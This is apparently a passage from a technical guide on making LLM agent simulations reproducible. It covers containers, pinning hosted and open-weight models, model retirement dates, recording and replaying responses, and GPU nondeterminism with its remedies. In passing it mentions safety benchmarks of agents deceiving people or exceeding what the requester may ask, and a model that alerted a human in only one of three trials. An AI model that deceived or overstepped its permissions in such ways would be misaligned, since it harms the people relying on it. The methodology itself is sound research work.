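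The authors have to learn Nix or Guix and write their own package definitions for any software its collection lacks. Guix's official collection contains only free software, so a team that uses Nvidia's CUDA libraries to run a model on a GPU has to get them elsewhere. For a team with a working Dockerfile and a finished paper, saving the built image is much less work. Nix or Guix makes more sense for a simulation that other groups will modify for years.

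Many universities do not allow Docker on their shared computing clusters because it usually relies on a background service with administrator rights. Apptainer instead runs containers with the user's ordinary rights. It also stores each image as a single file, which is convenient for archiving. It can convert a Docker image, so authors don't need a second recipe. The converted file's checksum differs from the Docker digest, so authors should publish both.

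Apptainer also isolates the program less by default. It normally makes the user's home folder visible inside the container and passes on the user's environment variables. Python may then load a NumPy version from the home folder instead of the one in the image. The option `--containall` prevents this, so the published run command should include it.

### What an image leaves out

A container uses the host's kernel (the part of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices) and GPU driver, because an image contains neither. An image can include the CUDA libraries, but they need a suitable driver on the host. A different GPU or driver may change the model's numerical output. Authors can record the kernel version with `uname -r` and the GPU model and driver version with `nvidia-smi`.

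The image also excludes external services. Even a complete image of Emergence World would have lacked the four vendors' models, the New York weather and the news feeds. Open-weight models could go into the image, but their parameter files often take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so authors commonly let the program download them when it first starts. The program should request an exact revision and check its hash. Otherwise, it may download different files later, as can happen with a movable tag.

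The way a container is started, including the command, the connected folders and any memory limit, also affects the run. Some simulations need several containers at once. Each test in *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) takes place in an artificial company whose mail, finance and other services run in five to seven containers. A release of such a simulation needs both the images and a file that describes how the containers fit together.

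The image should leave out API keys. Docker warns that an environment variable set in one layer stays readable there even if a later build step removes it. Anyone who downloads a published image can therefore read a key that its author set in the Dockerfile and then deleted.

### Testing the package on a clean machine

Authors are poor judges of whether their own package is complete, because their computers already contain everything it needs. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that uses an LLM agent to install software projects. While repairing a failed installation, the agent may leave behind cached packages, altered settings, or the effects of commands it never added to the installation script, just as researchers do over months of work. The system therefore reruns the finished script in a new container and accepts it only if it works there.

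For a simulation, the test needs a computer or virtual machine with no copy of the project, no cached images and no access to the authors' private accounts. Someone who did not write the code downloads the release, compares the file checksums, loads the image and follows the instructions. The tester recomputes one published table from the logs, then replays part of a run with the network switched off. A replay needs no outside service, so if it fails without a connection, something is missing from the package.

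The tester should also build the image separately from its Dockerfile. Docker's `--no-cache` option repeats every build step, but fetching the base image again also requires `--pull`. Throughout, the tester notes every missing file and every command that needed changing. The authors then correct the release, and the tester starts over on an empty machine, because the old one now contains the fixes.

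Zhao and Lin report such a test of DeputyBench, a benchmark of whether AI agents in a company do only what the person asking has permission to request. An LLM agent that had not helped to build the benchmark started from a clean container with package version 1.3. It could not copy the code repository because the package contained an incremental bundle, a file with only the more recent part of the project's history, which depended on a missing earlier commit. Zhao and Lin's own computers presumably already had that commit.

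After receiving the missing part, the agent built new images and replayed 108 reference trajectories from six sampled tasks. All 108 matched the stored scores and the numbers of tool calls and audit record entries. The agent also reproduced the more than 5,600 values in two sets of earlier results. It documented 11 obstacles in the package or its environment, and Zhao and Lin state that it did not succeed unaided.

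The reference trajectories are examples that the authors prepared, not recordings of the models they evaluated, so the replay tested the artificial company and the scoring but not the models. Using an LLM agent as the tester makes the exercise easy to repeat. But agents are increasingly good at working around gaps that would stop a human reader, so the list of obstacles is more informative than the final match.

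Version 2.0 of the package fixes the documented problems. It has a self-contained repository, locked Python dependencies, replay commands and checksums. The stated requirements are a recent version of Docker, about 10 GB of disk space and a network connection for installing images and libraries. The 108 matches came from version 1.3 with the missing part added. An agent that had helped with the packaging checked version 2.0, and Zhao and Lin do not count that check as an external replication. They also describe the earlier test as reproduction on the authors' side. Outsiders cannot yet try either version because the package is still internal.

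## Keeping the model available and recording its answers

The container image for the grain store names a language model but does not include it. Readers depend on the model's provider or a download site for access, and the model may have changed or disappeared by the time they need it.

### What a model name refers to

Providers use two kinds of name for hosted models. A dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, should always refer to the same version. An alias, such as `gpt-5-mini`, can move to another version, as a container tag can. Glama's *Release Notes*, a third-party copy of xAI's documentation, describes a similar scheme for xAI's models, in which the plain name means the latest stable version and a dated name means one specific release.

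Providers can point an alias to a new model with little warning. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that by late June 2026 `gemini-flash-latest` pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July Google clarified that the two weeks' notice it gives before moving an alias applies to breaking changes. A new model that accepts the same requests but behaves differently may not count as a breaking change.

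An undated model name isn't always an alias. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 only as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 has both a dated and an undated name. Researchers should look up the most specific name available and record it with the date of every call. They should also save the model name returned with each response, which can be more precise than the one they requested.

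Even a snapshot doesn't fix how the provider runs the model. Hydari and Iqbal list several influences that can shift the token probabilities before sampling, including numerical precision, routing between servers, and which requests the provider processes together. They write that a seed usually cannot remove this variation in a managed service. When OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023, it promised only a best effort at repeatable sampling. Its responses also included a `system_fingerprint`, a code for the configuration of its servers. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, the service has changed, but equal fingerprints do not guarantee equal answers.

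Some providers are also removing the settings that researchers used to control sampling. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, `top_p` or `top_k` (the last two limit sampling to the more probable tokens). On older versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject non-default values. Google has also dropped sampling parameters from newer Gemini models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Researchers therefore can no longer follow the common advice to set the temperature to 0 on many hosted models.

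### How long four hosted models last

The four models that populated Emergence World in spring 2026 had very different prospects by November:

| Model | Status at its own provider | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Active | Retirement no earlier than 17 February 2027 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Preview, apparently still served | No shutdown date found |
| GPT-5-mini | Deprecated but working | Shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
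| Grok 4.1 Fast | Retired | 15 May 2026 |

The Gemini entry is the least certain. The 1 June version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave no shutdown date. A later reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gave none either. It added that Google announces the end of a preview model at least two weeks ahead. The release notes that Releasebot collected from mid-September to 12 November do not mention the model.

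Switching from the GPT-5-mini snapshot to the alias won't keep the model available longer, because OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both. Users asked about this in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Since then, OpenAI has changed its recommended replacement from `gpt-5.4-mini` to `gpt-6.1-terra`. A promise to document a retired model's closest successor therefore needs to specify a date for identifying that successor.

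Providers handle requests for retired models differently. Anthropic returns an error. xAI keeps the old names working but answers with another model. According to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for either version of Grok 4.1 Fast now go to Grok 4.3. A replicator could run the whole simulation, get different behaviour, and attribute the difference to chance. According to the forum reply about Gemini, requests for retired names will return an error, but on 8 October Google announced that it was routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash to newer models. A replication script should therefore stop if the returned model name is not the expected one, and the replicator should also check the retirement list.

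Retiring a model can also make a study's scoring impossible to repeat. Emergence World used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify deception. Google's June list gave 16 October 2026 as the model's earliest shutdown date, but Google withdrew that date in August, according to Tech Dev Notes. Releasebot's copy of the later notices shows that Google restricted the model to past users on 18 September and announced on 2 November that it would send all requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from December. Researchers who had not used the model before therefore lost the access they needed to repeat the classification before the model was deprecated.

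Developers give little notice before retiring a model, compared with how long a paper stays in use. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. When OpenAI retires a base model, models fine-tuned from it also become unavailable, which matters for safety studies that train a model to misbehave and then observe it.

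Retirement dates also depend on where people buy access. Anthropic's schedule does not cover Amazon Bedrock or the Claude models that Google manages. GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.6 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user found a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 on one Google platform and none on another. These differences sometimes help a replicator. For example, Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, last updated in May 2026, lists the model on Azure, which may have kept it longer than xAI did.

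Authors should record the channel they used and look up the model's retirement date before they start a long study. If they want outsiders to replicate a finding about a hosted model, they need to release their materials some months before that date. They also need to run any additional seeds of their own before the model is retired.

### Fixing an open-weight model

An open-weight model avoids these deadlines, provided that researchers save the right files. Most such models are on Hugging Face, a site whose repositories keep a history of changes. The first command below downloads the files of one commit:

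```
hf download <organisation>/<model> --revision <commit> --local-dir model
sha256sum model/* > model.sha256
```

The second command writes a checksum for each file. Anyone with a copy can later verify it against these checksums, even if the owner has deleted the repository. Model names in local software are no more reliable than a provider's aliases. Khatchadourian recorded one model as `granite3.3_latest` in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) and cautions that such names alone do not identify fixed weights. Thupakula's study of coding agents, *Before the First Edit?* (2026), used a stricter procedure, in which the program that started each run checked a pinned hash of the model's manifest. This check takes moments and can prevent days of simulation with the wrong model.

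The weights determine the answers only together with the software around them:

| Item | What it does | How it may change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens | The owner updates a file in the repository |
| Chat template | Joins instructions, messages and tool descriptions into one text | An update alters the wording or spacing; some templates insert today's date |
| Quantization | Stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory | One model name covers a 16-bit and a 4-bit version |
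| Inference engine | Runs the model | A new version brings other default settings or numerical routines |

The tokenizer and template usually come with the weights, so the commit and checksums cover them unless the engine substitutes its own. Quantized versions often come from other people, in which case authors should pin the repository those people published. The engine belongs in a container image with an exact version. Authors should also save the final text that the template produces for at least one prompt, since an inserted date or a missing instruction is much easier to spot there than in the configuration.

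### Choosing between the two

An open-weight model is the better choice when the research question is about the agents' situation, such as whether they break a rule more often once grain runs short. Other groups can then run the same model for years, change one condition at a time, and inspect its internal computation.

A finding about a particular hosted model, however, can't be tested on a different model. Suppose agent B ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and broke the rule about one day in five. If a replicator substitutes an open-weight model and the new agent never breaks the rule, the original finding may still be correct. The new result shows only that the finding does not extend to the substitute. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 is retired, outsiders can check the old logs and the world's code, but they can no longer test how often the model breaks the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models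 takes away access researchers need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date.

Studying only open-weight models would leave out many of the systems that people use. A reasonable compromise is to run the main experiment on the hosted model and a smaller version of it on an open-weight model. Later researchers can rerun the smaller version, which also shows from the start whether the effect depends on one company's model.

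### Recording the responses

Whichever model they choose, researchers should record its responses, so that others can replay the run without it. The recorder sits between the simulation and the model and works in four steps:

1. It saves the full request as sent, including the model name, all messages, the tool descriptions and the settings, but not the API key.
2. It saves the response as received, before the simulation interprets it. Errors and retries get their own entries.
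3. It computes a hash of the request and stores the response under that hash.
4. During a replay, it hashes each new request, finds the stored response with the same hash, and returns it without contacting the model.

A log can easily record the request that researchers intended to send instead of the one their program sent. Khatchadourian's logs showed a temperature of 0 for the Claude models, but the program had never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so those results describe the provider's default setting. A logged request is also incomplete if it refers to a prompt stored on the provider's servers. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of its reusable prompt objects for 30 November 2026, and after that nobody could retrieve the prompt text from a log that contains only the identifiers.

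The same study shows why the raw response matters. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list. The surviving records don't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A grain store log has the same flaw if it shows only "takes 0" for an unreadable reply.

The recorder should put each request into a standard form before hashing it, because two libraries may write the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash. The recorder can also leave out values that are new on every run, such as a request number. Authors should publish these rules, because dropping too much would give different requests the same hash. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields merely to improve agreement.

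One request may also have several responses. If agent B's first reply is unreadable and the program sends the same prompt again, both replies have the same request hash. The recorder has to keep them in order and return the unreadable one first, or the replay would skip the failure.

### When one byte changes

Suppose a replicator replays the grain store with a different version of NumPy. Everything matches until the evening of day 2, when the random generator gives a harvest of two sacks instead of one. The store now holds 16 sacks, and the first prompt on day 3 differs from the original in one character:

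| | Text in the prompt | Stored response |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | The store holds 15 sacks. | Found |
| Replay | The store holds 16 sacks. | None |

The two prompts have different hashes, so the recorder finds no stored response. This miss means the fault occurred after the last successful match. If the recorder had returned the responses in their original order, the agent would have received an answer to the 15-sack prompt and the run would have continued with the wrong amount of grain.

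An extra space in the prompt template would also cause a miss, this time on day 1, even though the state of the world would be correct. The hashes alone don't show whether a miss came from a harmless space or a wrong harvest, so the replicator also needs the stored requests, to compare the two texts and see what changed.

When checking the published run, the program should stop and show both texts, because returning the most similar stored response would hide the error. A replicator who wants to explore what would have happened can call the live model, but from that point on it is a new run, and the log should mark where it begins.

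### Live reruns and controlled replay

Khatchadourian's Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness is a protocol for repeating and comparing runs of agents that use tools. It distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries its tools again and may receive new data, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return frozen data or respond according to fixed rules. A difference in a live rerun could come from the agent or from the data, and controlled replay rules out the data. Controlled replay also needs a rule for handling tool calls that the agent didn't make in the original run.

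Both designs call the model again, unlike a replay of its recorded responses. Khatchadourian's controlled replay fixes the tools' responses to test whether the agent repeats itself. Replaying recorded model responses tests the simulated world's code, because the agent's responses are fixed. A simulation can support both kinds of replay if it logs the responses of the model and the tools.

Khatchadourian applied the comparisons to 2,957 existing runs of two invented office tasks with simulated tools. On one task, correcting faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case with a negative trade price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three trials, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. In a safety study, whether the model alerted a human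 could matter more than its final decision.

Running the model locally did not guarantee repeated answers either. On the other task, which concerned suspicious transactions, all local models ran with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decisions and its sequence of tools on all 50 cases, while GPT-OSS 20B repeated its decisions on 86% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions on 82%, but the comparison favors it because it had to agree across only three trials, and the local models across eight. If a model independently gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, all its answers will match 73% of the time over three trials but only 43% of the time over eight.

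### What a replay cannot show about the model

A replay works equally well with responses that somebody wrote by hand, and a matching file checksum does not rule that out.

In one of Thupakula's experiments, 236 of 240 recorded runs gave exactly the same output on replay. The other four differed in the text of failed attempts to install software without a network connection, but the order of actions and the final state of the files matched. The archive contains the agents' actions without the full model conversations, and Thupakula writes that it supports "action replay, not independent authentication of model generation".

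While a hosted model is still available, replicators can gather some evidence about whether it produced the recorded answers. They can send it a sample of the recorded requests, several times each, and see whether the recorded answers look typical. An unusual answer could mean that the record names the wrong model or omits an instruction, but it may still be genuine.

With an open-weight model, researchers can check a recorded answer without rerunning the simulation, as long as they have the weights. They feed the prompt and answer into the pinned model and compute the probability of each token in the answer. A series of tokens that the model would almost never produce under the stated settings suggests a different model, a different template or an edited log.

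## Stating the hardware and controlling numerical differences

Two groups can run the same model weights in the same container image and still get different replies. The type and number of GPUs, and the mix of requests that the GPUs process together, affect rounding in the model's arithmetic, and a rounding difference can change a word in the reply. Replicators therefore need to know what hardware the original run used. They also need to know this to judge whether they can afford to repeat the run.

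### What to put in a hardware statement

The example below is an invented run in which ten agents share an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and make 10,000 calls to it in total.

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 NVIDIA H100 PCIe, 80 GB each | They determine memory, speed and rounding |
| Host machine | 64 processor cores, 256 GB of memory | It runs the simulated world |
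| Disk | 140 GB for weights, 20 GB for the image, 5 GB for logs | The download may not fit |
| Software | Versions of the GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch and the inference engine | Any of them can change the arithmetic |
| Parallelism | Each layer split across all 4 GPUs | It changes how the GPUs add up results |
| Precision | 16-bit (BF16) weights, computation and cache | It determines the size of rounding errors |
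| Batch settings | At most 10 requests at once, deterministic mode on | They affect rounding and speed |
| Time | 30 hours, or 120 GPU-hours | Readers can plan and price the run |
| Tokens | 80 million read, 3 million written | Readers can estimate the cost elsewhere |

The GPU's full name matters because "H100" covers several products. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) specifies four H100 PCIe cards, each with 80 GB of memory and 114 streaming multiprocessors (groups of cores). The number of multiprocessors can affect how software divides up a calculation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the compiler version and the connections between GPUs among the things that determine a trained model's behaviour. The hardware statement for a run on several GPUs should include both.

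GPU-hours and token counts stay useful longer than a dollar price. A study of a hosted model can't describe the provider's GPUs, so its hardware statement covers the machine that ran the simulated world, the number of model calls and tokens, and the bill.

### Estimating the memory

Each parameter takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, so 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. The weights don't fit on one 80 GB GPU, and they leave only 20 GB free on two.

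The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In every layer it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. The size of this key-value cache (KV cache) is:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. KV heads are the separate groups of keys and values within a layer, and the last factor is the number of tokens in memory at once, across all requests. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. If ten agents each have a history of 32,000 tokens, the cache takes 105 GB. Adding the 140 GB of weights brings the total to 245 GB.

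The inference engine usually leaves part of the GPU's memory free. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the engine use 90% when they measured memory in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. At that setting, two 80 GB GPUs would provide 144 GB, which would leave 4 GB for the cache, or about 12,000 tokens for all ten agents together. Four GPUs would provide 288 GB, enough for the 245 GB and some temporary working memory.

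Agents' histories grow, so a run that fits in GPU memory on the first day may not fit on the twentieth. The memory estimate should use the longest history the program allows. A replicator with less memory can process fewer agents at a time, but this changes which requests the GPU handles together and may change the replies.

### Why temperature 0 and a seed are not enough

Temperature 0 and a seed control how the program selects a token from the model's probabilities, but they don't fix the probabilities. The model computes these from long sums, and a computer can get a different result when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

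Rounding causes this. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

| Order | After the first addition | After the second addition |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

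Together, the two small numbers are just large enough to round the result up. If the computer adds them to 1 separately, rounding removes both. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but other numbers produce small differences.

The order of additions depends on how many requests the engine processes together, as a batch, to keep the GPU busy. The calculations run in kernels, small programs that use the GPU's many cores. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many others are in its batch. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by adding the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size.

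Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), argues that numerical differences in ordinary inference do not come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, although that explanation is common and Yuan and colleagues also mention thread scheduling. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. However, the first row of a matrix gave a different result when they multiplied it alone than when they multiplied it with 2,047 others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern in whole models. They ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch, and the top-ranked token never differed between the two solo passes. This helps replicators, because an engine can control the order of additions within a batch but not which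 core finishes first.

Batches vary even on a private server. If the grain store program queries agents A and B at the same time, their requests share a batch until one reply ends, and the other continues alone. Small differences in timing determine when each request joins. Sending one request at a time removes this variation but leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused. The engine may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse earlier computation for its opening part, and either can change the order in which numbers are added.

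These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the text continued differently. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 predictions by a small model, made one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of predictions in which the top two tokens were closest.

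Once a token has changed, the model continues from different text. Gond and colleagues compared 512-token replies generated alone with replies generated in varying batches. The replies often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Numerical differences can also change sampled outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four models on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Even with a fixed seed, a small change in probability can select a different token when the draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens. Batching can also change which random numbers a request receives if requests share a generator. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, therefore offers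 a separate seed for each request.

### How large the effect is

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct completions, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

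That experiment used one prompt on one model. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Their tests at temperature 0 covered 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with more significant digits than BF16) and in FP32. The table gives standard deviations across the configurations for two of the models. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

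| Model and test | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | Accuracy, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | Reply length, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Accuracy, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| | Reply length, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | Accuracy, percentage points | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
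| | Reply length, tokens | 211 | 48 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 9.15 points correspond to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, accuracy varied by only about one point. Yet the DeepSeek model produced different texts for over 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so its outputs have more opportunities to diverge than Qwen2.5's.

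Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion parameters or a wide range of GPUs, so readers can't tell from a hardware statement how much a particular change will matter.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models with sampling, and averages over many runs were much steadier. With 64 samples per AIME'24 problem, mean accuracy varied across configurations by less than one percentage point for every model and precision. Researchers who only want to know a behaviour's frequency can therefore often do without exact arithmetic and spend the money on more runs.

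### Batch-invariant kernels

SGLang and vLLM, another open-source engine, both offer a deterministic mode based on batch-invariant kernels. Users turn it on in SGLang with the option `--enable-deterministic-inference` and in vLLM by setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. Both modes make the engine slower because the usual kernels get some of their speed from adapting to the batch.

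Published slowdowns differ, as do the models, workloads and units behind them:

| Measured by | Engine and setting | Cost of deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Prototype in vLLM; Qwen3-8B on one GPU; 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 42 seconds instead of 26 (62% more time); 55 seconds before an improvement to one kernel |
| LMSYS | SGLang; Qwen3-8B on one H200; 256 requests, with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each of input and output | 24% to 55% more time |
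| Gond and colleagues | SGLang; Llama-3.1-8B on H100 PCIe; 4,096 requests per workload | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports the often-quoted average slowdown of 34%. That average covers only two of the three available implementations of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. The slowdown with the third was 45% to 55%. The same slowdown is a smaller percentage when measured in tokens per second than when measured in time. The 24% to 36% drop in tokens per second reported by Gond and colleagues means 32% to 56% more time, similar to the LMSYS figures. None of these tests used a 70-billion-parameter model on several GPUs, so authors should time a short part of their own simulation. At 34% more time, the 30-hour run above would take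 about 40 hours.

Throughput can fall even more on a shared server. In one test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Support for deterministic inference depends on the hardware and the engine version. An earlier version of vLLM required Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 or B200. By June 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also listed some older Nvidia GPUs, AMD's Instinct series and Intel GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists which features work with each attention implementation. For example, FlashInfer does not support SGLang's cache for shared prompt openings in deterministic mode. A long simulation repeats much of each agent's history in every prompt, so losing this cache could slow the run more than the slower kernels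 do.

A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of additions on one GPU type with one software version. Even when an A100 and an H100 are both supported, each may reproduce its own output exactly while their outputs differ.

The number of GPUs can also change the output, because engines that split a layer across several GPUs have to add the partial results from each. At launch in September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode worked with one or two GPUs but needed further changes for more. It also supported only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Batch-invariant kernels alone do not guarantee the same output when the number of GPUs changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses this problem. A replicator who wants identical text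 therefore needs the same GPU type, GPU count and software as the original study.

### Verifying tokens and rolling back

LLM-42, developed by Gond and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels for writing and checks their work afterwards. It proceeds in three steps:

1. The engine writes a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It processes these tokens again in a group of fixed size. The fixed size gives the same order of additions every time.
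3. If both passes agree, the engine releases the tokens. Otherwise it keeps the matching part and the checker's next token, discards the rest, and continues from there.

The engine also replaces the KV cache from the fast pass with the cache from the check. Otherwise, small differences in the stored numbers could affect later tokens even when all the earlier ones matched.

Checking takes little time because the model can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. In the worst workload, the engine recomputed 11% of the tokens.

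LLM-42 is most useful when only a few requests need deterministic answers, because the others can skip its check. Simulations rarely benefit from this, because any agent's message may end up in another agent's prompt. In Emergence World, even the agent that wrote the newspaper would need the check. LLM-42 also does not make different types of GPU produce the same results. When a model runs across several GPUs, LLM-42 needs a communication method that adds partial results in a consistent order, which the default method may not do.

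### Higher precision and different GPU types

More digits make rounding errors smaller, so fewer tokens change. According to Yuan and colleagues, running entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 280 GB for its parameters alone in FP32. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores most parameters in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different texts across configurations.

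FP32 makes agreement likely but doesn't guarantee it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens among 32,640 FP32 predictions, but their model had only half a billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million token choices in larger models and found near-ties of every size they could measure. Reducing rounding noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but no level of precision short of exact agreement eliminates them.

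Cooper and colleagues developed ReproFuse to get that exact agreement across GPU types. Nvidia's GPUs have specialised matrix-multiplication units whose internal rounding differs between generations. In the model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications), ReproFuse replaces these units with basic FP32 operations, which have standardised rounding. It also fixes the order of additions for each matrix shape, whereas ordinary software picks whichever order is fastest on the local GPU.

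They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems, using a single A100, L40S or H100 each time. The table shows how many problems gave different texts on at least two of the GPU types at temperature 0:

| Method | Problems with different texts | Combinations of model and test with any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31% to 100% | 12 of 12 |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% | 5 of 12 |
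| ReproFuse | 0% to 0.08% | 1 of 12 |

ReproFuse's 0.08% was a single problem, which the researchers traced to the attention calculation on the H100. ReproFuse does not control that calculation, but its linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every test.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but that doesn't mean it is faster than ordinary BF16. Like LayerCast, it must compute in FP32 and can't use the units that make modern GPUs fast. The biggest gains came on the L40S, where memory traffic slowed LayerCast most. ReproFuse is still research code, tested on small models on one GPU at a time, and a team with a 70-billion-parameter model can't yet rely on it.

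For most teams, the practical choice is a deterministic mode on a common GPU type that other groups can rent. FP32 or LayerCast makes more sense if the model is small and replicators will probably have different GPUs.

### What length does

The earlier estimate for the grain store extends to runs of any length: if each call independently has a probability p of giving a different reply, all N calls match with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The values of p below are illustrative:

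| Calls | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

If p is 0.1%, the first difference would come after about 1,000 calls on average, a tenth of the way through a run of 10,000. p would need to be about one in 200,000 for the 10,000-call run to have a 95% chance of matching throughout.

Without a remedy, real rates of differing replies can be much higher than 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues repeated problems in BF16 on the same GPU at temperature 0, with batches that varied between runs. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, between 6% and 25% of the compared texts differed. At a rate of 6%, even the grain store's 60 calls would have a 2% chance of all matching. The grain store's rate would probably be lower, because its replies are much shorter than worked answers to mathematics problems.

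Calls are not really independent, and p varies. A prompt that puts the agent in a close dilemma may produce more near-ties than a routine one, and batches vary more on a busy server. The formula is still a useful guide. Cooper and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the tokens within a reply, and their predicted divergence rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones.

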